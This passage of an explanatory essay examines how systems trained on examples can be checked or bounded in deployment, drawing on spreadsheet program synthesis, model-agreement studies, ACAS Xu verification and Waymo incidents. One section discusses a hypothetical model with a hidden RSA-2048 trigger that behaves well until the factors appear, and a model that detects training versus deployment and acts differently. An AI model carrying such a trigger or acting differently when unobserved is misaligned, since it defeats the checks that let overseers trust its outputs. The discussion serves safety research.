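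For ten methods, the shortfall is at most 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and less than one point after 100,000. This limit holds for any sequence of events, including one with sudden shifts, as long as the loss measure meets mild mathematical conditions.

The comparison is only with the available methods, so if all ten have learned versions of grue that switch on the same day, their average will go wrong too. The method also depends on knowing how each prediction turned out, which is impossible for a past climate that left only ambiguous traces. Spelda and Stritecky accept this, and say that such reconstructions are optimal only relative to what people can observe now.

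### Sampling the inputs themselves

A designer can sometimes make the assumption true by collecting the deployment inputs first, labelling a random sample of them, and using the system on the rest. The labelled and unlabelled inputs are then random parts of the same collection. This holds however the inputs were produced, even if they span several decades or somebody chose them to cause trouble, so long as that person couldn't predict the random selection.

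Suppose a spreadsheet has 10,000 bibliographic entries sorted by date, oldest first, and 5% of them are from 2000 or later. If the user labels the first few hundred rows, the rule "extract the last number if it is below 2000, and otherwise leave the cell blank" will fit every one. If the user labels 300 random rows instead, about 15 of them will be recent, and the chance that none will be is about one in six million. If the file contains no recent entries, the rule does no harm to this user.

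The one remaining difference between the two parts is that the system has seen the answers only to the labelled rows. Johannesson's rule relies on this difference. Selecting the training examples at random doesn't remove it, but random checks after training do. Once the system has produced all its outputs, the user draws a new random set of rows and compares the outputs with the right answers. A rule that is right only on its training examples will fail almost immediately.

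Checking one system also takes far fewer labels than the earlier bound requires, because the calculation doesn't have to cover every rule the system might have learned. Suppose a user checks 300 random outputs from a batch of 10,000 and finds no errors. If 100 outputs in the batch were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 4.7%. So the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 100, or 1%, are wrong (the exact limit is 97). With one error among the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

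The result doesn't depend on the size of the rule language or the source of the training examples, which could come from another file or another decade. It does depend on the order of events. If the user tries one system after another until one passes, the chance that a bad system passes by luck grows with each try. If twenty systems each get 100 of the 10,000 outputs wrong, and the user draws a new set of 300 checks for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%.

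Finding no errors in 300 checks is also far from enough to establish the strict version of the reply. A sample of that size would miss a single error in the batch 97% of the time. To be 95% sure of catching it, the user would have to check 9,500 outputs, which would leave little benefit in having a system.

### "Learning the prior"

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way to extend this design to questions whose answers nobody yet knows, such as forecasts. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version and calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

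Suppose someone has a set of past questions with answers and a different set of new questions. The usual approach is to train a neural network on the past set and run it on the new one. Many rules fit the past answers, so the result depends on which one the network happens to learn. In the simplest form of Christiano's alternative, a person studies the past cases and answers a random sample of the new questions. The network learns to predict that person's answers from the sample, then predicts their answers to the remaining new questions. The person generalises from the old questions to the new ones, so the network only has to generalise from a random sample to the rest of the same set.

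If there are too many past cases for a person to study, the procedure looks for a set of background notes, Z, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the notes. The second adds up how well forecasts based on the notes fit the known answers in the past cases. The network then learns to predict what a person who accepted the notes would say about the new questions. This wouldn't suit a designer who wants to avoid human models, because the network is trained only to imitate a person's judgement.

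Two other alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, disagreed about what the random sampling achieves. Hubinger accepted that if the data in training and in use are identically distributed, the error rate on held-out cases is a good guide to the error rate in use. But he thought that they never truly are, because people train a model on one set of cases and rely on it for another, and that a capable model might detect the difference and act on it. He thought the proposal's real advantage was that a person with the notes could check any of the model's answers. Checks chosen at random give a fair estimate of the model's average performance, even if the training data came from somewhere else.

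Shah objected that this was still the same assumption. Someone who checks random answers is splitting the deployment data into two identically distributed parts and applying the usual theorem. Anything that breaks the assumption also makes the checks unreliable, as when a model can predict which answers will be selected or detect how much time has passed.

Shah, using a device of Christiano's, imagined a model that forecasts the next fourteen days of COVID cases from the last fourteen. The model uses a sensible formula until someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that was published as a challenge to codebreakers. After that, it predicts a billion cases. This is a grue-like rule that switches when the factors appear. Random sampling would make the training questions and the later ones look alike, but the model could still tell the two periods apart. Hubinger answered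 that a model has less freedom to misbehave if a person may check any answer than if people trust it because of its training.

By the end they agreed that a model is more likely to be good at its task when its training data resemble the data used to check it, and that its measured error rate can be trusted when the checked data resemble the unchecked data. They still disagreed about whether a person could accept a persuasive justification from the model instead of working out the answer themselves. Shah was wary of assuming that whatever convinces a person is true.

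Shah seems to be right on the main point, that random checking is ordinary sampling. But Hubinger's emphasis is useful when a system is specified only by examples, because it means the examples can come from almost anywhere if the checks come from the inputs the system meets in deployment.

### Failures too rare to sample

Random checks limit how often a system errs, but not how bad an error can be. A system might learn from N labelled questions and then answer 10N more from the same pool, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a disastrous answer to each question, in training or in use. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano accepts that his proposal leaves this problem open, since it secures good performance only on average.

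Continuous checking limits the damage from a lasting switch. If a user checks a random 3% of outputs and the system starts getting everything wrong, it will produce about 33 wrong outputs, on average, by the time the user catches one. That may be acceptable for a spreadsheet, but not where a single wrong output would be a disaster.

Designers can also use adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and the designers train the first one not to misbehave on them. Christiano devised the RSA-2048 example, which he called silly, to show how this can fail. The second system might be able to predict exactly what the first one will do when given the factors, but it can't produce an input that sets off the bad behaviour unless it can factor the number.

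Such a condition might eventually occur in use. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a smaller, 260-digit number in the same series. Aaronson's *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* discusses a Sydney group's estimate that a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, about a tenth of the previous estimate. Aaronson finds this entirely plausible, though he has not verified the details.

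A model with this trigger would be dangerous in a service that runs for decades and takes inputs from anyone, but harmless if all its inputs were collected before the factors were known.

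## Can agreement be checked when the inputs are known in advance?

The bounded-deployment reply is strongest when the user has every input the system will receive. In a spreadsheet column, for example, the remaining rows are the only inputs left, so software can run every rule that fits the examples on all of them and compare the outputs. If the outputs always match and at least one of the rules is right on those rows, the software can pick any of them.

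Suppose a user has a column of names, wants the surnames, and types "Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace". The software's rule language contains only rules that copy one word from the cell, counting from the start or the end. Two rules fit the example, "last word" and "second word". Both return "Turing" for "Alan Turing". For "John von Neumann" they return "Neumann" and "von", so the software can detect that it needs to ask the user. For "Mao Zedong" both return "Zedong", but the surname is Mao, and comparing the two outputs does not reveal the error.

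### How Flash Fill keeps the surviving rules

Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* describes the system behind Flash Fill and opens with an exchange on an Excel help forum. A user wanted to extract phone numbers from messy text. An expert's third attempt, which satisfied the user, looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. A rule that accepted only digits might have worked equally well, as might one that accepted only numbers starting with 865, since all the numbers in the user's examples did. The 865 rule is grue-like, with any other area code as its switching condition.

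Gulwani calls programs observationally equivalent if they give the same outputs on the inputs in the spreadsheet. The software can therefore stop once the remaining programs agree on every row, even if there is more than one. This design choice follows the bounded-deployment reply, that a system need not generalise correctly beyond the inputs it will meet. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a system that stops asking the user questions at the same point.

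A practical language can contain 10^20 programs that fit one example, too many to list, so Flash Fill stores them as a graph. For the output "Lovelace", the graph has nine nodes, one for each position before, between or after the letters. An edge runs from each position to every later one, 36 in all. Each edge represents a piece of the output, such as "Love", and carries a list of ways to produce that piece, either by copying it from the input or by typing it as fixed text. Every path from the first node to the last represents a set of programs that join pieces together. The lists are compact too, because they store the options for the start and end of a copied piece separately. A thousand ways to describe the start and a thousand ways to describe the end make a million rules, but take up only two thousand entries.

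Each further example produces another graph, and intersecting the graphs leaves the programs that fit all the examples. In Flash Fill's real language, a program that writes "Lovelace" in every row fits the first example, so comparing all the programs that fit it would reveal a disagreement on almost every row. A second example, "Turing" for "Alan Turing", rules out that program.

Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, explain that the software can run the whole stored set of programs on each new row and highlight the rows that produce more than one output, as their Excel prototypes did. Gulwani's version fills a cell normally if there is only one output, fills it with the top-ranked output and highlights it if there are several, and writes "??" if there are none. The user can correct any cell, and the correction becomes another example. In tests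 on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team, no task needed more than four rounds.

One of Gulwani's colleagues used the prototype to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" directory. The software had no way to refer to the word "pictures", but it found a rule that gave the right output. The rule copied the number of visits if the page's address contained six slashes, which was true of all the picture pages in the sheet and no others. This rule could easily fail on another website, but it did no harm for this user.

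### Asking about the user's own rows

The Excel author John Walkenbach warned that Flash Fill could produce "lots of bad data", because users might not notice the exceptions. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, by Mayer, Soares and colleagues, quotes this complaint and presents FlashProg, an interface that asks the user about such exceptions. FlashProg takes the top-ranked program and creates up to ten rivals by replacing parts of it. It runs them on the user's own file, finds the first place where a rival's output differs, and asks which output is right. FlashProg also describes the program in English and lets the user replace parts of it directly.

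With the column of names, a tool like this would prompt the user to choose "Neumann" or "von" as the output for "John von Neumann", but it would not prompt them about "Mao Zedong". A user who files von Neumann under N picks "Neumann", which leaves "last word" as the only remaining rule. A user who wants "von Neumann" has to type it in, and then no rule in the small language fits. That is inconvenient, but it at least shows that the language is too small.

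Mayer and colleagues tested FlashProg on 29 people, who extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a bioinformatics log. Each person used the basic interface for one file, added the clarifying questions for another, and added the program view for the third. The researchers counted errors at 31 points they had chosen in advance. People made fewer errors with the clarifying questions (p = 0.01) and with the program view (p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold), and neither feature significantly changed how long they took. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the questions 5.4 for usefulness on average, and the program view 4.2. More than 50 other people started the study but gave up, so the ratings may come from unusually patient users.

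The questions also seemed to make people more confident in their results (p = 0.07), but not more willing to trust the program on other inputs. That was sensible, because the questions had tested the program only on the current file.

FlashProg compares only a few rival programs, so the remaining programs may disagree even when it asks no question. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) tested a wider comparison on 791 tasks. Users who had to find every wrong row themselves would have had to do so 4,840 times. When the software compared the top-ranked remaining programs and a random sample of the others, usually on every row, users had only 3 errors left to find, but the software asked 5,082 questions about rows that were already right. When it grouped rows with similar-looking outputs and considered only a few from each group, the needless questions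 fell to 276 and the missed errors rose to 193. The second version would probably suit someone tidying a mailing list, but it would not suit anyone who needs every row to be right.

Tiwari and colleagues also discuss a case where the surviving rules are likely to agree on a row that the user should still be asked about. A user gives the output "12" for "12 in", and another row contains "30 cm". Most candidate rules treat both rows the same way, even though the unit has changed. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also group the inputs by format and ask the user about "30 cm" because it looks different. This wouldn't help with "Mao Zedong", which has the same format as "Alan Turing".

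### Learning from the unlabelled rows

Flash Fill learns its programs from the examples alone. BlinkFill (Singh, 2016) also uses the unlabelled rows. It finds the patterns that all the rows in a column share, then considers only rules built from those patterns.

In one of Singh's cases, some medical billing codes in a column lack a closing bracket. The user changes "[CPT-00350" to "[CPT-00350]". The simplest rule adds a bracket to every cell, so Flash Fill gives a second bracket to the codes that already had one, and the user has to supply another example. BlinkFill uses the pattern common to all the rows, "[CPT-" followed by digits, and learns to copy everything up to the last digit and then add a bracket, which is right for both kinds of row.

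On 207 real tasks, BlinkFill needed 1.27 examples on average, compared with 1.53 for Flash Fill, and ran 41 times faster on average (11 times at the median). Some of the speedup may come from BlinkFill's simpler language, which has no conditions or loops. Singh estimates that this language covers more than 88% of the Flash Fill tasks that the Excel team supplied.

An unlabelled row is evidence against a rule that gives no output for it. For example, "third word" extracts the surname from "Brandon Henry Saunders" but gives no output for "William Lee". The rule "last word" wrongly returns "Zedong" for "Mao Zedong", but this error can't be detected without a label because nothing in the cell shows which word is the surname.

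Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, cite Vapnik's advice that someone solving a problem should "not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Their system, SYNTRA, chooses between lists of outputs, one output for each row, rather than between programs. Two programs that produce the same list count as one hypothesis, so "green" and "grue" would be the same hypothesis for a jeweller whose emeralds all predate the switch.

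SYNTRA has one language model write candidate programs, each of which produces a list of outputs, one per row. It then picks the row whose answer is guaranteed to eliminate the most lists, and asks a second language model to choose between the candidate outputs for that row. The test used 119 text tasks, each with one example, four further rows, and a mix of right and wrong candidates. SYNTRA got all four rows right on 93.3% of the tasks, compared with 66.6% for a randomly chosen candidate.

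The second model might well be able to identify Mao as the surname. But SYNTRA queries it only on rows where the candidates differ, so this helps only if some candidate has already returned "Mao". Using a language model this way also reintroduces a system trained on human text, which Kumar and Garrabrant's designer wanted to avoid.

### When are the survivors certain to be right?

A simple theorem gives the conditions. Let R be the rule language, f the intended rule, and C the set of rules in R that fit all the examples. Call an input safe if every rule in C gives the same output for it.

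**Theorem.** If f is in R and the examples are correct, then on every safe input the shared output is f's output.

**Proof.** Since f fits the examples, f is in C. On a safe input every rule in C gives the same output, so they all give f's output.

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, build a system on this principle. It answers only if all the surviving rules agree and otherwise returns "don't know". They point out that no system using the same language can answer more often without risking an error, because wherever this one returns "don't know", at least two surviving rules disagree, and either could be the intended one.

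Unlike the bounds from learning theory, the theorem assumes nothing about where the examples or the inputs come from. Even an opponent who chooses them can only make the system answer less often. But the theorem assumes that the language contains the intended rule. A language of word positions cannot express "surname", so the theorem does not rule out a wrong answer on "Mao Zedong".

For a fixed list of rows, we need only the weaker assumption that the language contains some rule that matches the intended one on the examples and on those rows. The slash-counting rule matched the intended rule on the picture pages, and "last word" matches it on a column that contains only Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing. If the column also contains Mao Zedong, no rule in the language is right on every row.

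Khani and colleagues tested their method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about American geography, each paired with a formal database query. They used 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system can build new queries by combining old ones. Given the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out the query for "area of Ohio" by adding and subtracting their parts. Infinitely many mappings from questions to queries fit the training examples, but the researchers prove that if two of them, chosen with suitable randomness, agree on an input, then with probability 1 all of them do.

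The system found the right components for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, and it made no errors. The best conventional system at the time was right on 91.1% of questions but offered no such guarantee. Khani and colleagues suggest using their method as a first filter and passing the remaining questions to people. (Whether a system can still decline the right inputs after a shift is a separate problem.)

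The researchers acknowledge that their assumption is false for real questions, so their perfect score is an experimental result that doesn't follow from the theorem. They had already adjusted the language to bring the assumption closer to the truth. The word "largest" translates to different terms in "largest river" and "largest city", so a rule that translates each word separately can't get both right. They used pairs of adjacent words instead. A designer who didn't know about this problem might have chosen single words.

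### What if the language is unrestricted?

Suppose the language contains every possible function from inputs to outputs, and there are at least two possible outputs. Then no unlabelled input is safe:

1. Take any unlabelled input x and any surviving rule h, and let h′ be the same as h except that it gives a different output for x.
2. Since x is not one of the examples, h′ also fits them all, so h′ survives and disagrees with h about x.

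This generalises Goodman's example of marble number 100. However many examples the user supplies, the programs that fit them disagree about every other row. So "last word" and "second word" agreed on "Alan Turing" partly because the language was so small. The designer had already specified part of the task by choosing that language.

Flash Fill also discards some programs that fit every example. Its language includes conditions, so it can express the rule "last word, but leave the cell blank if it contains a digit". But the algorithm divides the examples into as few cases as it can, and adds a condition only if it needs more than one case. If a single unconditional rule fits all the examples, Flash Fill doesn't keep the rule about digits. This excludes a large family of grue-like rules because they are complicated, even though they fit the examples. The programs Flash Fill keeps may therefore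 agree on an input for which an excluded rule would give a different output.

The method can still be useful to someone who wants to avoid describing the task. Gulwani designed the language after studying what people asked for on Excel forums, and the same language handles phone numbers, dates and names. It contains information about what people generally do with text, but nothing about a particular user's task. A suitable language may be much harder to write for an unfamiliar technical task, because there may be no forum of similar requests to study.

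Enlarging the language makes it more likely to contain the intended rule. It also adds survivors, so the set of safe rows can shrink but never grow. Gulwani and colleagues extended Flash Fill's language with rules that look up text in tables, such as a table of months. Suppose we add a rule that looks up each person's surname in a biographical table. It returns "Lovelace" for "Ada Lovelace", so it survives, and it returns "Mao" for "Mao Zedong". The survivors now disagree on that row, so the software highlights it, where before it would have returned "Zedong" without a warning. The user may have to answer more questions as a result.

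Correcting the row without enlarging the language might not work. If the user has already given the answers for Lovelace and Turing and then types "Mao" beside "Mao Zedong", Flash Fill's algorithm looks for a condition that separates the new example from the other two. Its conditions refer to patterns of letters, digits and punctuation, and all three cells contain two capitalised words, so it would apparently find none. Gulwani's procedure for catching typing errors would then treat the correction as a likely mistake and suggest "Zedong".

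### Agreement between trained models

For tasks beyond a small language of text operations, a designer could run several trained AI models on the same inputs and ask a person about any inputs on which the models disagree. The theorem doesn't cover this method, because it considers every rule in the language that fits the examples. The models are only a small sample of possible systems, and perhaps none of them has learned the intended rule.

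*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. All four gave the same answer to 85% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, and 99.5% of those shared answers were right. But unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. Liu's figures imply that the panel agreed on about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions and got six of those wrong. On MMLU-Pro, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of all the questions.

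Liu found that when models made the same mistake on GPQA, they were applying the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. "The surname comes last" is a similar convention, and models that all rely on it would wrongly agree that Mao Zedong's surname is Zedong.

Liu's test on programming tasks is closer to the spreadsheet case. Two programs counted as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. When the whole panel agreed, 95.2% of the programs passed further tests and about one in twenty still failed. When the panel was split, 52.9% passed.

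*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one model was right, so a panel that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6%. For deciding which answers to check, unanimity is much safer than a majority, though it would leave more questions for a person to answer.

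Choosing models from different companies may not reduce correlated errors much. Liu found an error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.68 between repeated answers from a single model. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not help either.

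In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models got six of 46 GPQA questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again, so checking either model for consistency would not have exposed the mistake.

Most of these tests use questions posed in words, so they are only indirect evidence about systems specified by examples. But such systems could share errors for the same reason, if their designers build in the same assumptions.

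### Does such a small domain need generalisation at all?

A sceptic could say that the reply works here only because the task is trivial. A user who has every row could fill in every row, and a system that only has to be right on a finite list is no better than a lookup table.

A designer can know every input in advance without knowing the outputs. For example, the owner of the adding machine uses only the numbers from 0 to 56. Suppose the rule language contains addition and every variant of quus, where a variant with cut-off k adds two numbers if both are below k and otherwise returns 5. The designer supplies one example, 56 + 0 = 56. This eliminates every variant with a cut-off of 56 or less, because those variants return 5 for this sum. Every variant with a higher cut-off agrees with addition on all 3,249 pairs. One example therefore determines the other 3,248 answers, even though infinitely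 many rules remain, whereas a lookup table would need all 3,249 answers to be supplied.

The saving can also be large in practice. One of Gulwani's colleagues needed a line of computer code for each country's dialling code and expected the job to take about an hour. After two examples, the prototype filled in more than 200 rows correctly, and the job took less than a minute. Lee and colleagues found that the number of questions SYNTRA asked grew more slowly than the number of rows. If each answer rules out at least half of the remaining lists of outputs, ten answers are enough to narrow a thousand lists to one, however long the lists are.

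The system generalises from the labelled rows to the unlabelled ones, but it doesn't have to generalise to rows that aren't in the file.

The sceptic's objection is stronger when the user doubts that the language contains a suitable rule. The user then has to check some of the rows on which the survivors agree. Checking a random sample of the finished column can limit the overall error rate, and would quickly show that the rule "last word" fails on a list of Chinese politicians. But if Mao Zedong were the only such name in a long column, the sample would probably miss him. To be sure of catching the error, the user would have to read the whole column, which would still be quicker than typing it.

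## Can inputs outside the intended domain be kept out?

Most systems receive inputs that nobody has seen in advance, so their designers can't check outputs row by row as a spreadsheet user can, but they can try to limit which inputs reach the system. Suppose a few lines of code make the quus machine reject everything except whole numbers from 0 to 56. A shopkeeper who adds 5 to a running total of 60 then gets an error message instead of the answer 5. The machine is no better at adding, but the shopkeeper now knows that something is wrong.

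This code combines a type check (the input must be a whole number) with a range check. The program enforces both, so neither depends on anybody remembering a rule. A fixed list of permitted inputs is stricter, and if the list is short, a designer can test every item before release. But ten fields with 100 permitted values each allow 10^20 combinations, too many to test one by one. Range checks can handle that many, but they let through combinations that nobody had in mind. A medical form that accepts any age from 0 to 110 and any height from 40 to 220 cm would accept a four-year-old who is 190 cm tall.

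Range checks keep out almost no images or free text from outside the intended domain. For example, a check that each pixel's brightness is between 0 and 255 accepts every possible image, including random static.

### Rules about what a product is for

If nobody can write the limit as a range, the maker can state in words what the product is for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation calls this the "intended purpose", as set out in the label, the instructions and the manufacturer's promotional material. Suppose software is sold to look for fractures in X-rays of adults. Authorities can act against a manufacturer that markets it for children without the required assessment, and a company that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. But the regulation doesn't make the software reject a child's X-ray if a doctor submits one. In the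 United States, doctors may generally use an authorised device on their own patients for purposes outside its labelling.

The EU AI Act has a similar notion of intended purpose. Under its rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, an organisation that uses a system must follow the provider's instructions. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This comes close to a legal duty to keep deployment inputs within the intended domain. National authorities enforce these rules, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

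The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse. If doctors will predictably use the fracture software on children, its provider must assess that risk even if the instructions say the software is for adults. The law therefore doesn't allow a provider simply to assume, as the bounded-deployment reply requires, that inputs will stay within the stated limits.

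### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is close to an ideal case for the reply. Each of its seven inputs, which include the distance to another aircraft, the angle to it and the speeds of both, has a known range. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had already computed the desired advisories and stored them in a table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totalling less than 3 MB, to replace the table.

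The networks also give answers for situations between the table's entries, where they might go wrong. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't rule this out. Their program searches a whole region of inputs for any that violate a stated property, and proves the property for that region if it establishes that there are none. One property is that the network must advise "strong right" when an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, with angles and speeds in set ranges.

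Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is linear, and standard methods can decide whether a violation exists. Checking every pattern could mean 2^300 cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by temporarily allowing a unit's input and output values to violate the ReLU rule, then correcting them. It splits the problem into cases only when a unit needs correcting too often.

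Katz and colleagues tested ten properties in 171 combinations of property and network. They proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. They judged 35 of the failures acceptable because they came from the networks' tendency to repeat the previous advisory. The remaining failure was a real disagreement with the table, which they planned to fix by retraining. The method would also expose a grue-like rule whose switching condition lay inside one of the regions, if the rule broke the property there.

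One of the 2017 proofs took about 50 hours. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs each settled all 186 queries about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. At least 35 of the 47 must be failures that Katz and colleagues had already accepted. The programs can be wrong, however. On the competition's main set of problems, eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect or unsupported result.

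Proofs that cover a whole domain are still mostly limited to systems with few inputs. In the same competition, three programs settled every query about controllers with two to six inputs, over all states within set bounds. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only to test whether changing some pixels of a particular image could change its label. Network size is part of the difficulty, but nobody knows how to write "all photographs of a stop sign" as a set of pixel ranges either, so there is no defined region for a proof to cover.

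Proving a few properties is also much weaker than proving agreement with the intended rule. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table, entry by entry. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57% to 70% of the entries for turns. Some of these mismatches may be minor, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one. But a designer couldn't tell from the proved properties alone that mismatches were so common.

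A table allows a more direct solution. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran the networks on every table entry for two simplified systems, one for horizontal manoeuvres (about 2.2 million entries) and one for vertical manoeuvres (about 36.5 million). The networks were right on 99.65% of the horizontal entries and 97.77% of the vertical ones, and the researchers stored the correct answers to the rest in a small extra table. The combined system checks the extra table first, so it is right on every entry. The horizontal version takes up under 5 MiB and the vertical one about 223 MiB.

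Christensen and colleagues say of this task that "the problem is not generalization", and they train and test on the same data. The guarantee covers only the listed points. In flight, the system treats each situation as the nearest listed point, so its behaviour between points depends on how good that approximation is. The horizontal system would treat an intruder 80,000 feet away as if it were 56,000 feet away, the largest distance listed, unless a separate range check rejected it. Scaling up would also be hard, as Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specification of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in their horizontal version.

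### Robotaxis inside their service area

A driverless car's equivalent of these input ranges is its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only in a set area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

J3016 is voluntary, but regulators can make a domain binding. California has required companies to certify that their driverless cars can't drive themselves outside the declared area. Under the equivalent international text, iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a Level 3 system should prompt a person to take over when the car leaves its domain. Level 4 systems, which include today's robotaxis, must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" themselves, meaning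 a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Guidance from the University of York adds that the car has to detect when the defined conditions no longer hold.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco, where Waymo runs robotaxis. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

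The cars were inside their service area, and Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights by programming the cars to treat them as four-way stops. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said that its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But a car would sometimes request a confirmation check, and Smart Cities Dive reports that these requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond. The number of signals dark at once was unusual, and a car can't tell that number from the intersection in front of it.

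The fallback had a similar weakness. Under the J3016 definitions, stopping in the current lane can count as a minimal risk condition, since it may be the safest thing for one car to do. But when hundreds of cars do it at once, they can block a fire engine. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns of the same problem in an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

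At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted its driving software and trained its hotline staff. It declined to say how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't tell whether it could cope with another surge.

Other problems in 2026 also arose on roads where the cars normally drive. Waymo issued a recall in June after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over cars that passed stopped school buses. On 17 November 2025, Waymo had finished updating its software to fix this, but NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the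 Software Fix*). Investigators will examine whether the fix was adequate and have not yet reached a finding.

Stopped school buses are common on American streets, so the cars are sometimes doing the wrong thing inside their domain. A tighter boundary would be a poor remedy unless it kept them away from school routes altogether. The failure is in the reply's third premise, which concerns behaviour within the permitted range, and not in the fourth, which concerns staying within it.

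None of these incidents gives an error rate. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, notes that Waymo's own data show its cars causing far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers do. A robotaxi service could therefore satisfy the statistical version of the reply but not the strict one. Waymo's cars are evidence about how hard it is to limit the inputs a system meets on a city street. They are not specified only by examples, though, because they also follow some rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as the one about dark signals.

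### Variables that nobody records

A check on whether an input is inside the intended domain can only test what someone records. The table behind Christensen and colleagues' horizontal system assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and speed is not one of the networks' inputs. If a much faster aircraft approached, its distance and angles could be within range, and the system would give advice meant for a slower one. The real ACAS Xu takes both speeds as inputs, but it leaves out other things. Christensen and colleagues mention that some descriptions of the operating domain include the weather and the pilot's reaction time, neither of which the networks receive.

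This kind of failure doesn't require a grue-like rule. Write x for the recorded inputs and u for an unrecorded one, and suppose the right answer is f(x, u). If u had the value u₀ in all the examples, the best rule the system can learn is f(x, u₀). When u changes, the system goes on applying the same rule, but the rule may no longer be right. A preference for green over grue wouldn't help, because if the right answer for some x depends on u, no function of x alone is right in both conditions. (How much accuracy falls in practice depends on the task and the shift.)

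One remedy is to record u. After the power cut, Waymo updated its software to give the cars more information about regional outages. But a learned rule can then change its behaviour depending on the new field, just as the definition of grue depends on the date.

A designer can avoid this by giving the field to the check but not to the learned system. For example, a clock could shut down an emerald classifier at the end of the year, while the classifier receives only measurements of the stone. The date then limits when the classifier runs but can't become part of any rule it learns. This works only for variables the designer has thought of, and only where the system can safely stop. Shutting down an emerald classifier does little harm, but a robotaxi that stops in the road during a blackout can block traffic.

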